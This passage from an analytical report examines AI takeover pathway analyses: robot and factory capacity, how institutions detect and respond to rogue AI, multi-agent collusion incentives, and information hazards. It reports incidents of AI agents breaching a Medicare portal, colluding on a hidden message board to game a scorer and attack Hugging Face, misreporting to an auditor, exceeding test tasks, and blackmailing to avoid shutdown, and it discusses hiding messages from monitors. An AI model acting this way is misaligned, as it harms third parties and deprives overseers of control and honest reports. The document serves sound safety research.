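| Robotic arms | 570,000 |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 |
| Humanoids | 16,000 |

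The robots that exist in large numbers couldn't maintain a power station. Humanoid robots have a suitable shape for that work, but they are scarce and not yet good enough at it. Most can't yet do much useful work, and buyers want them mainly for research or marketing.

Vermeer and colleagues leave the software update abstract, without explaining how an adversary would get robots from many manufacturers to accept one. The safeguards they describe suggest some of the obstacles an adversary could face. Regulators could require robots to take updates only while plugged in at authorised charging stations. Manufacturers could leave out any strength, sensors or computing power that a robot's job doesn't require. Vermeer and colleagues admit that such limits would make robots less useful as well as less dangerous.

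### Factories and growth

An AI that needed more robots than the world has would need factories to make them. Denain and Rivière imagine demand for robots soaring at the end of 2027, when robots become good enough at manual work. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's speed into force at a joint. The world makes about 3 million of one type a year, and each humanoid needs six, so current supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

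Denain and Rivière think suppliers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The estimates are for factories with ordinary human managers and don't include robots that build other robots, so a very capable AI might expand production faster. But money and urgency probably can't remove every delay. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

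Binder looks further ahead, to an economy in which machines do all the work. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the American economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because extra machines are of little use without extra workers. If factories could also build machines to do the workers' jobs, far more output could go into expansion. Binder uses 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 American industries bought from the others, to calculate that production could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays.

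That rate applies only once automated industry exists. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and another two to double again. He also assumes that AI can do the cognitive work people do and that investors will rush to fund the robots. Investors would have good reason to, because a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

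The growth estimates make it more plausible that people would hand physical industry over to AI. Binder argues that a country would find it hard to forbid automation while its rivals grew rich from it, and Sotala makes a similar argument about competing companies. The estimates give much less support to the idea that an AI could acquire this industry while people were trying to stop it, because enormous factories need suppliers, permits and tens of thousands of willing workers.

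One of Binder's arguments assumes that people will cooperate with the AI. Suppose machines can do nineteen of every twenty tasks. Binder points out that the workers freed from those nineteen could all move to the remaining one, so production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. But if the workers refuse, they can halt production, because machines can't do that remaining task.

### Keeping resources when people object

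In all the business trials, the AI had permission to use what it was given. A hostile AI would need to keep its resources after people withdrew that permission, and the trials offer very little evidence on whether it could.

The little opposition the AIs faced in the trials came mostly from people having fun. Anthropic's staff spent months trying to trick the AI running the office shop. During a vote on a name for the shop's AI chief executive, they confused Claude so thoroughly that it announced that one of them had become chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control. According to Slashdot, *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked the AI running their vending machine into giving away its entire stock. Anthropic suspects that many of the models' mistakes came from their training to be helpful. A hostile AI might be less obliging, but it would also face opposition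 from banks, courts and police forces.

An AI that already runs a company, like the one in Sotala's catalogue, can skip much of this step because it has the company's money and staff. An author would still have to explain how the AI keeps control of them, because the company has owners. Suppose the AI manages a delivery firm with 200 warehouses and 5,000 employees. If the directors decide to remove it, the bank will follow the directors' instructions, and most employees probably will too. Perhaps the firm couldn't operate for even a day without the AI, so switching it off would risk bankruptcy. An author could support that explanation with evidence on how companies cope when essential software fails.

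Running a delivery firm also wouldn't meet RAND's requirement of operating without people, since the firm's computers would depend on power stations that people maintain. Binder's fully automated economy would meet it, but building one would take years, and the AI would have to keep people's trust for most of that time.

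## Whether institutions would notice and respond in time

If an AI needs years to build up its own industry, people have years to find out and stop it. Many accounts address this problem only with a phrase such as "evades detection". A popular explainer, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, suggests that a rogue AI could "evade oversight, replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down", but doesn't describe what governments or network operators would do in the meantime.

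To stop an AI, institutions generally have to get through five stages:

1. Noticing: somebody sees that something is wrong.
2. Attributing: they work out that an AI is responsible, and whose it is.
3. Telling: the news reaches people with the authority to act.
4. Deciding: those people choose a response.
5. Stopping or recovering: they halt the AI or repair what it did.

The phrase "evades detection" covers only noticing and attributing, not the later stages of a response. Those stages matter unless an AI can stay hidden until nobody can stop it, and many of the catastrophes in these analyses would become visible before they were complete. Vermeer's geoengineering AI, for instance, would have to change the whole atmosphere. Once people know what is happening, the outcome depends on how quickly they can pass on the news, agree on a response and carry it out.

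The phrase also leaves out ways for an AI to succeed. Even if it hid badly, it might still succeed because a warning went to the wrong official or because ministers couldn't agree.

Pathway analyses rarely model these later stages. Carlsmith and Kulveit et al. say the most about deciding, but they discuss political failures that last for years. Sienicki and Sienicki come closest to covering every stage. They include detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, but don't estimate how long each would take.

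### Three months from breach to prime minister

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

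| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 4 days |
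| The prime minister's office finds out | About 19 September | 4 days |

OpenAI's email reached the Australian government on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public that the agency's security staff checked daily. Somebody read it on 11 September, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Any of these could be considered the date the government knew.

About 90 per cent of the 92 days passed before OpenAI sent the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI also stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. In a faster-moving crisis, the government's own nine days could matter more than OpenAI's delay.

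OpenAI found the breach by looking back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The agent had first tried, and failed, to get non-public data from another Australian body, the Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's timeline has no entry showing that either institution noticed anything at the time. The breach could have been a warning shot in Carlsmith's sense, but apparently nobody had seen it by July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

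Developers may also find it harder to notice problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

The Medicare case is a poor guide to attribution. OpenAI was examining its own agents' records, so it already knew whose agent was responsible. If Services Australia had discovered the intrusion first, it would have had to work that out without those records.

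The case also offers little evidence about stopping an AI. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept any access to the portal, so Australian officials only had to repair the weakness. The harm seems to have been small too, since Albanese said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

For these reasons, 92 days is not an estimate of how long a hostile AI could operate before a government found out. A quiet visit to a statistics portal gives nobody an urgent reason to investigate, whereas a power cut would. But the Australian government learned of this breach only because the developer told it. The developer of a more dangerous system might not know what the system had done, or might not want to disclose it.

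### Why the published times can't be compared

Other figures make institutions look much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. Reporting deadlines in American state laws fall between those 35 seconds and the Medicare delay. California's SB 53, which Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists among several texts addressing loss of control, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

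| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | OpenAI decides to halt a job | The model's output stops |
| 2.5 hours | An OpenAI agent gets online from a training sandbox | OpenAI stops it |
| 72 hours (New York) | A developer learns of a critical safety incident | The developer has to have reported it to the state |
| 15 days (California) | A developer learns of a critical safety incident | The developer has to have reported it to the state |
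| 92 days | An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | The prime minister's office finds out |

The 2.5-hour figure comes from Stan (2026), *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. The 35-second figure covers only the last stage, after somebody has noticed the problem and decided to intervene, so comparing the two doesn't show that OpenAI has become about 250 times faster. If OpenAI had spent 2 hours and 15 minutes of that incident noticing and deciding, and 15 minutes stopping the agent, a 35-second halt would have cut the total by less than 10 per cent.

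The 35-second figure also applies only to models running on OpenAI's research infrastructure, not to a copy on somebody else's computers. Halting a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done.

The legal deadlines are for reporting an incident once the company has learned of it. If both laws had applied to the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had first learned of it on 12 August, its report would have been due in New York by 15 August and in California by 27 August. Both dates are at least two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But neither law would have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner, and its reports would have gone to American state officials, who would still have had to tell Canberra. The laws might not have applied, because they cover only incidents serious enough to count as critical.

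These figures also differ as evidence of actual performance. The 35-second figure comes from a company's description of its own system. The deadlines are limits that a developer could beat or miss, and the Medicare interval comes from a single event.

Recovering from an incident can take much longer than halting the activity that caused it. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind and couldn't resume most of its testing until around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. The institute is a specialist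 body and was dealing with its own agents. A hospital network or an electricity company would also have to keep its services running during the repairs.

### How governments might decide

In a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined whether institutions are ready for an AI that human oversight fails to restrain. They found that experts disagree about the best warning signs. Detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

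Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. The warning is reasonable, but they don't explain how the AI would get those resources.

They recommend mandatory reporting, whistleblower protections, regular drills and containment measures that developers can use quickly. Some governments have begun to prepare. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China includes AI security incidents in its emergency planning. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee also issued a guide for responding to security emergencies in generative AI services.

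Officials who lack a threshold for action might still improvise a good response. RAND's "Day After" exercises give some idea of how they might do this. Participants play senior officials in an imaginary crisis, discuss what to do, and then learn how the crisis has developed. By October 2025, RAND had run 52 of these exercises using nine scenarios, according to Girven, a member of the team.

Smith and colleagues ran a scenario four times in 2025 in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The participants' preferred response depended heavily on the culprit. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help quickly locking down networks. They thought doing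 both would be very difficult, so wrongly blaming China could turn the government against a country whose help it needed.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An institution can therefore start responding before it knows who is to blame. It could also set some limits to take effect automatically, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading after a steep fall in prices.

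Participants also wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they didn't know which systems those were, whether the government could shut them down, or how much harm that would cause. They would have needed help from the companies that make and operate the systems, some of which were abroad. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks they would use to organise the shutdown.

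These exercises are better for finding missing plans than for estimating how long a response would take. After a week of game time, the organisers told participants that AI agents had carried out the attack. The exercise did not cover how investigators established this or whether a week would be enough. Participants then thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far, but the organisers had written that spread into the scenario. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

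*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports on three exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France had to decide how to respond to criminals using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. In the scenario, the government had publicly backed the company that made the model. Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They couldn't assess the model independently and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting a mistake and turning on a company that the state had funded.

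This crisis came from misuse, and no AI had escaped control. In the first half, the government could at least put pressure on the developer. It lost that leverage in the second half, when a competitor released an equally capable model for anyone to download. An AI that had escaped its developer would probably be more like the second half, since no company could withdraw it.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Participants disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the groups that might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would help officials notice an outbreak, but they would still have to agree on what to do.

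### Times for both sides

To specify this step, an author would have to estimate how long each stage takes and how long the AI needs before nobody can stop it. If the stages happen one after another, institutions succeed when:

noticing + attributing + telling + deciding + stopping < time until nobody can stop the AI

Suppose an AI that manages a delivery firm starts spending the firm's money on its own project, which nobody could stop after 30 days. An auditor notices odd payments after 12 days and takes 4 more to trace them to the AI. The warning reaches the directors a day later. They need 5 days to agree on a response and 2 to remove the AI, so they stop the project on day 24, with 6 days to spare.

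If the warning sits unread in an inbox for another week, the total is 31 days and the response comes too late. It comes just as late if the recipients read the warning promptly but spend an extra week arguing. "The firm responds too slowly" describes both failures, but a better procedure for urgent messages would fix only the first, so an author has to explain which institution fails and why.

The AI's 30-day timeline would need just as much support. A delay as long as the Medicare one would last only about half of the six months that Denain and Rivière give as the minimum for building a robot factory in China. An author who blames slow institutions for the AI's success would therefore need to either describe an AI that can finish sooner or explain why people who knew about the factory would let the work continue.

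The AI's speed also affects how likely it is to be noticed. An AI that hurries may have to make larger purchases or attack more systems at once, which would make it easier to detect. Working slowly may avoid attention, but it gives auditors, inspectors and rivals more time to come across the AI by chance. An author who assumes the AI is both fast and secretive has to explain how.

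## How separate AI systems would act together

An AI trying to work quickly without attracting attention would benefit from the help of other AIs. They could divide its purchases among themselves so that none looked suspicious, or an AI that monitors payments could deliberately ignore the unusual ones. None of the analyses whose scenarios require AI systems to act together explains how they would do so, not even Sotala's, which includes scenarios with many AIs.

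"The AIs coordinate" covers several steps. Suppose the AI that runs the delivery firm wants help from a second AI, which checks payments for the firm's bank. It has to discover that the second AI exists and contact it without either company noticing. The bank's AI needs a reason to help, either because it wants the same outcome or because it gets something in return. Each has to believe that the other is what it seems, since an invitation to a conspiracy could come from an investigator. They have to agree on who gets what. The bank's AI must then keep the secret, even though it could tell the bank at any time and might benefit from doing so.

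### Copies and rivals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems can go wrong. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, systems with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for all of them. In collusion, systems cooperate when people don't want them to. A joint takeover would be collusion, and the AIs would have to avoid miscoordination and conflict to carry it out.

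Copies of one model may predict each other more easily, and a developer can give them exactly the same goal. But their interests can still conflict. Two copies are opponents if each has the goal of winning the same prize for itself. They share a goal in Hammond and colleagues' sense only if neither has a preference about which of them wins.

Even AI systems that share a goal can fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian conventions. Both were supposed to clear the road, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. The two models could probably have solved this problem by communicating, but that is harder for conspiring AI systems that need to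 avoid attention.

Rival systems also have to bargain. The delivery firm's AI lacks information about how highly the bank's AI values the project's success, or what it could get elsewhere. It may therefore offer too little and be refused, and the bank's AI has a reason to overstate the least it would accept. Hammond and colleagues point out that such failures come from the parties' incentives, so more capable AI won't necessarily avoid them.

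Rivals do sometimes collude successfully. After German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues cite this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. But petrol stations set prices repeatedly, so a station that undercuts its rival can expect the rival to respond. AI systems conspiring in a takeover may have no later chance to punish one that reported the others.

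### What a defector is offered

A small example shows how much the AIs' choices depend on the reward for reporting. The delivery firm's AI and the bank's AI each choose whether to join a plot or report it. If both join, the plot succeeds and each gets 50, measured by its own goals. If both report, they continue their ordinary work, worth 20 to each. If only one reports, it gets a reward, R, and the other gets 0 because its owners delete it. Each cell gives the delivery AI's result first.

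| | Bank's AI joins | Bank's AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery AI joins | 50, 50 | 0, R |
| Delivery AI reports | R, 0 | 20, 20 |

If R, the payoff for reporting, is 30, the plot is stable once both AIs have joined, because an AI that switched to reporting would get 30 instead of 50. If R is 60, each AI does better by reporting, so the plot is not stable.

Even with the lower reward, an AI that joins is taking a risk. If it thinks the other will join with probability q, joining is worth 50q and reporting is worth Rq + 20(1 − q). Joining is better only if:

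q > 20 ÷ (70 − R)

The AI has to be more than 50 per cent sure of its partner when the reward is 30, and more than 80 per cent sure when it is 45. Once the reward reaches 50, joining is never the better choice, however much the AI trusts its partner.

How the AIs divide the gains also affects whether one of them reports the plot. If the delivery AI insists on 70 of the 100 points, the bank's AI gets only 30, and any larger reward for reporting will tempt it to do so.

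*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a bounty for an AI that flags another's suspicious behaviour, given once an overseer has verified the report. The paper also suggests using AI observers that gain only from detecting collusion. A bounty would work only if the AI wanted what people offered and believed they would deliver it.

The reward could be useless if the AIs are copies that don't care which of them benefits, since neither would gain from a payment made at the other's expense. Hammond and colleagues also draw on decision theory to suggest that a copy might expect the other to choose whatever it chooses. It would then compare only joining together for 50 with reporting together for 20, and R would not affect its decision. To tempt such a pair, people would have to pay each copy more than 50 when both report. Philosophers disagree about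 whether this reasoning is sound, but an AI might follow it anyway.

Similarity matters even more in large groups. Suppose 700 AIs join a plot and each has one chance in a thousand of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.999 to the power of 700, or about 50 per cent. If they are so alike that either all report or none does, the chance of silence is 99.9 per cent. An author whose scenario relies on a large conspiracy therefore has to say how similar its members are.

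### Experiments with language models

When the reward is 60, the example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Researchers often use this game to test language models.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a 48-fold difference in how much models cooperate. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-off games, near the middle of the models' range. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size did, so a cooperative AI can't assume that a rival company's AI will be equally cooperative.

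Models also seem to cooperate with strangers more readily than people do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner, but only 28.5 per cent when their partners kept changing. The model Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and the model Phi's cooperation rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent when partners changed. This might make it easier for AIs to conspire, but it would also make them easier for an undercover investigator to fool.

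AI models have been less successful at sharing a limited resource. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which 15 models managed shared fishing grounds, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. Current models might do much better.

These games leave out most of what a conspiracy involves, because the researchers introduce the players to each other and cooperation harms nobody outside the game. Some studies also leave out rival models. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), which covers 10,000 pairs of agents, each of the five models played only against itself. Rival models that couldn't safely talk might have to rely on choices that seem obvious to both, as two people who lose each other in a station might both go to the clock. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language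 Models* (2026), which compares more than 20 models, warns that this can fail if different things stand out to different models.

Two exploratory results in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) bear more directly on secrecy. Agents built on the model GPT-6-Luna had to accept or reject each other's work. Those with a history of collusion accepted it without seeing the log of their partner's actions in 50 of 60 verdicts, compared with 5 of 60 for agents new to the task. But instead of covering for their partners, they all told an auditor that the log had never arrived. Agents that collude won't necessarily lie to protect each other, and a pathway that depends on months of silence requires them to do both.

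### The message board

The largest known case of AI agents coordinating against their developer's wishes occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI was running the test on tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened between 7 and 13 July. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

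Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the test's designers had included programs that nobody could break into by the required method. While looking for ways to cheat, one of these agents found a place to post messages that other agents could read, and asked for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. About 1,200 eventually took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

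The agents mainly wanted a passing score. They believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how it worked. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and that this was the main motive of about 60. About 30 others mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI wasn't checking the records this way, so a mistaken belief they shared helped keep the group together.

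The agents divided up the work without any person telling them to. One agent handed its notes to another that had the same task and more time left, and the second agent became a coordinator and issued hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. But agents also overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 adopted a way of proving who had written a message, but one agent acted on such a message without checking the proof.

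METR noticed no free-riding. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, occasionally under pressure from others. Their sacrifice was often limited, since many of them had little time left or thought they had already ruined their chances. Another agent abandoned an experiment because the risk to its score seemed too great.

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person about the group, and none that did so. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. Others recognised that the attack was wrong. One refused to take part, but a more typical agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

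The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more material than they could read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found mistakes in the agents' analysis and could not rule out that it presented the attackers too favourably.

### From a test score to a takeover

The case gives authors who describe pathways to catastrophe their first documented example of AI agents finding each other, agreeing on a goal and acting together at scale without a person instructing them to. The possibility is no longer hypothetical. "Without instruction" needs a qualification, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations. METR did not investigate how far that training explained their behaviour.

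But the agents had an easy version of the problem. About 95 per cent were instances of a single unreleased model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so all came from one developer. They had similar tasks and often understood each other's messages with very little context. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether the delivery firm's AI could recruit a rival company's AI at the bank.

The agents also had almost nothing to divide. A way of fooling the scorer is just as useful to the first agent after a thousand others have copied it, so the agents lost little by sharing it. Money, chips and control of a government are different, because what one AI takes, another can't have. The agents also weren't offered a reward for reporting each other, so we can't infer from their silence what they would have done if they had been.

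The shared aim was also short-lived. Each agent was trying to pass a test that would soon end, whereas an AI that seizes power would need allies whose aims outlast any single task. OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but this doesn't necessarily mean they shared a longer-term plan. OpenAI says it erased an earlier board on 6 July, and the agent that set up the main one two days later didn't know that any other existed. Even without a lasting plan, a tendency to cooperate can persist in a model.

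AI agents may appear organised without having a plan. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied thousands of agents that used a public wiki to help each other pass a timed test in June 2026. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Simple models in which agents copy whatever is in front of them reproduced most of the group's structure, including how many agents gathered on each page. Copying can spread a useful trick, but it is poorly suited to a secret project whose stages must happen in order.

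The case helps pathway authors least with concealment. The agents often tried to get around automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, about two days after they first got into its servers. They left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read, an average of nearly 60 per agent. Agents that needed to stay hidden for months would have to write far less or disguise what they wrote. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got a hidden message past an equally capable monitor 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5. Newer models may be better at this, but those rates are for a single message, and these agents exchanged thousands to organise a few days' work.

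## Whether detail is withheld because it is dangerous

An author who had worked out how thousands of AI agents could hide their messages from investigators might reasonably decide not to publish the method. Authors could have left other gaps in pathway analyses for the same reason. If so, they know more than they have written, and the gaps are not evidence of weak reasoning.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave this worry its usual name. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. Four of the kinds that Bostrom distinguishes matter most for writing about AI catastrophe:

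- Data hazard: specific data is dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- Idea hazard: a general idea is dangerous even without details, because a capable reader can work them out.
- Attention hazard: the information is already public, but discussing it shows an adversary which of many possible attacks is the most promising.
- Template hazard: people imitate a bad example, sometimes without realising it.

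Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing about it, because information brings large benefits and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge.

### What secrecy costs

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which secrecy made a danger harder to assess. In 2013, researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise. They asked to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no known antitoxin. Withholding the sequence also limited how many laboratories could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and whether existing antitoxins worked.

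The reason for the secrecy was therefore one of the claims that turned out to be doubtful, and the secrecy had made that claim harder to check. The same could happen with a pathway analysis. If an author withholds an account of how an AI would acquire a factory because they believe the method would work, nobody else can check whether it would. Readers also can't distinguish this author from one who has no method, since both would publish the same vague sentence.

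### The case for keeping quiet

The best argument for withholding detail comes from the purpose of a pathway analysis, which is to compare many routes to disaster and find the ones society is least prepared to block. Bostrom points out that as defenders get better at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, their conclusions become more useful to an enemy.

Lewis and colleagues give two examples of warnings that did harm without providing any technical detail. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that the weapons must be useful and developed its own. Al-Qaeda began its biological weapons programme because of American concern about bioterrorism.

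An author may also be unsure how dangerous a detail is. Lewis and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to have worse consequences than overestimating it. That reasoning is especially strong when the possible harm is human extinction.

An author who withholds detail because it is dangerous might not say so. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. The safest course would then be to write "the AI acquires resources" without mentioning the omission, which looks the same as carelessness. The caution explanation is therefore hard to refute by looking for admissions, and easier to test by looking at which steps are left abstract.

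### AI systems as readers

A newer worry is that published analyses could influence AI systems themselves. Developers train language models on text that includes science fiction about hostile machines and research papers about how AI might seize power. A model could learn from these that an AI is supposed to behave badly. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and it resembles Bostrom's template hazard.

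Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, varying only the training text about AI, then gave each one thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, inspired by the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

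| Training text | Misaligned choices, on topics the added text covered | Misaligned choices, on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories and articles about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The results partly support the worry. Removing discussion of AI led the model to make better choices, so existing text seems to have an effect. Adding more bad examples had a small effect, and only on scenarios like those in the added text. After the kind of further training that developers use to make models helpful and safe, the model given extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away, but they also found that some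 ways of adding such text caused a lasting increase in it.

The amount of text matters too. The documents added in the main stage of training came to about 5 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads). A long paper of 50,000 tokens would be one hundred-thousandth of that. A famous scenario that thousands of people retell would have more influence, but an obscure fault tree probably has very little.

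Some evidence also comes from commercial models. In a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), this wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers trained the models on documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad. Whether cheating led to wider misbehaviour seems to have depended on the documents used in training.

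*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests to avoid being shut down. It argues that safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation the models fell back on what they had learned earlier about how AIs behave. One sign of this was that Claude behaved worse when the AI in a test had a different name. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

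In a public statement quoted by Euronews (2026), Anthropic blamed the behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil. The experiments show that adding good examples helps, but that could be true wherever the bad behaviour came from, so they don't quite establish Anthropic's explanation. Kutasov and colleagues call science fiction only the "most likely" source of the models' expectations.

These findings do little to explain the gaps in pathway analyses. Ten of the twelve analyses in the comparison came out before 2026, when Tice and colleagues published what they call the first controlled study of the problem. The experiments measured what a model would choose to do, not whether it had learned how to do it, so a vague story in which an AI gains power "in secret" might set as bad an example as a precise one. An author worried about bad examples would have most reason to avoid describing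 why an AI would turn against people, yet the analyses describe harmful goals in more detail than almost anything else.

A model might also learn useful methods from a detailed account, such as how to avoid a particular monitor. These experiments didn't test that separate danger, which is closer to a data hazard. Publishing a scenario can also spoil it as a test, because later models may have been trained on descriptions of it. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario.

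If bad examples turn out to matter, authors could respond without leaving steps blank. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Developers can add good examples themselves, whatever other people publish. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the blackmail research, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test, although the company changed several parts of its training in that time.

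### What caution predicts

If caution explains most of the gaps, we should expect to find four things:

- Authors say that they are withholding something.
- Gaps fall mainly where detail would help an attacker.
- Authors fill in the harmless parts of a step and omit only the dangerous ones.
- Fuller versions exist for readers whom somebody has vetted.

Sienicki and Sienicki say most clearly that they withhold detail because it is dangerous, calling their analysis "deliberately non-operational". This could explain why they describe no attack, but not why they name the steps on resources and coordination without explaining them. They could refuse to describe weapons and still discuss who would pay for an AI's computers, or why two AI systems would trust each other.

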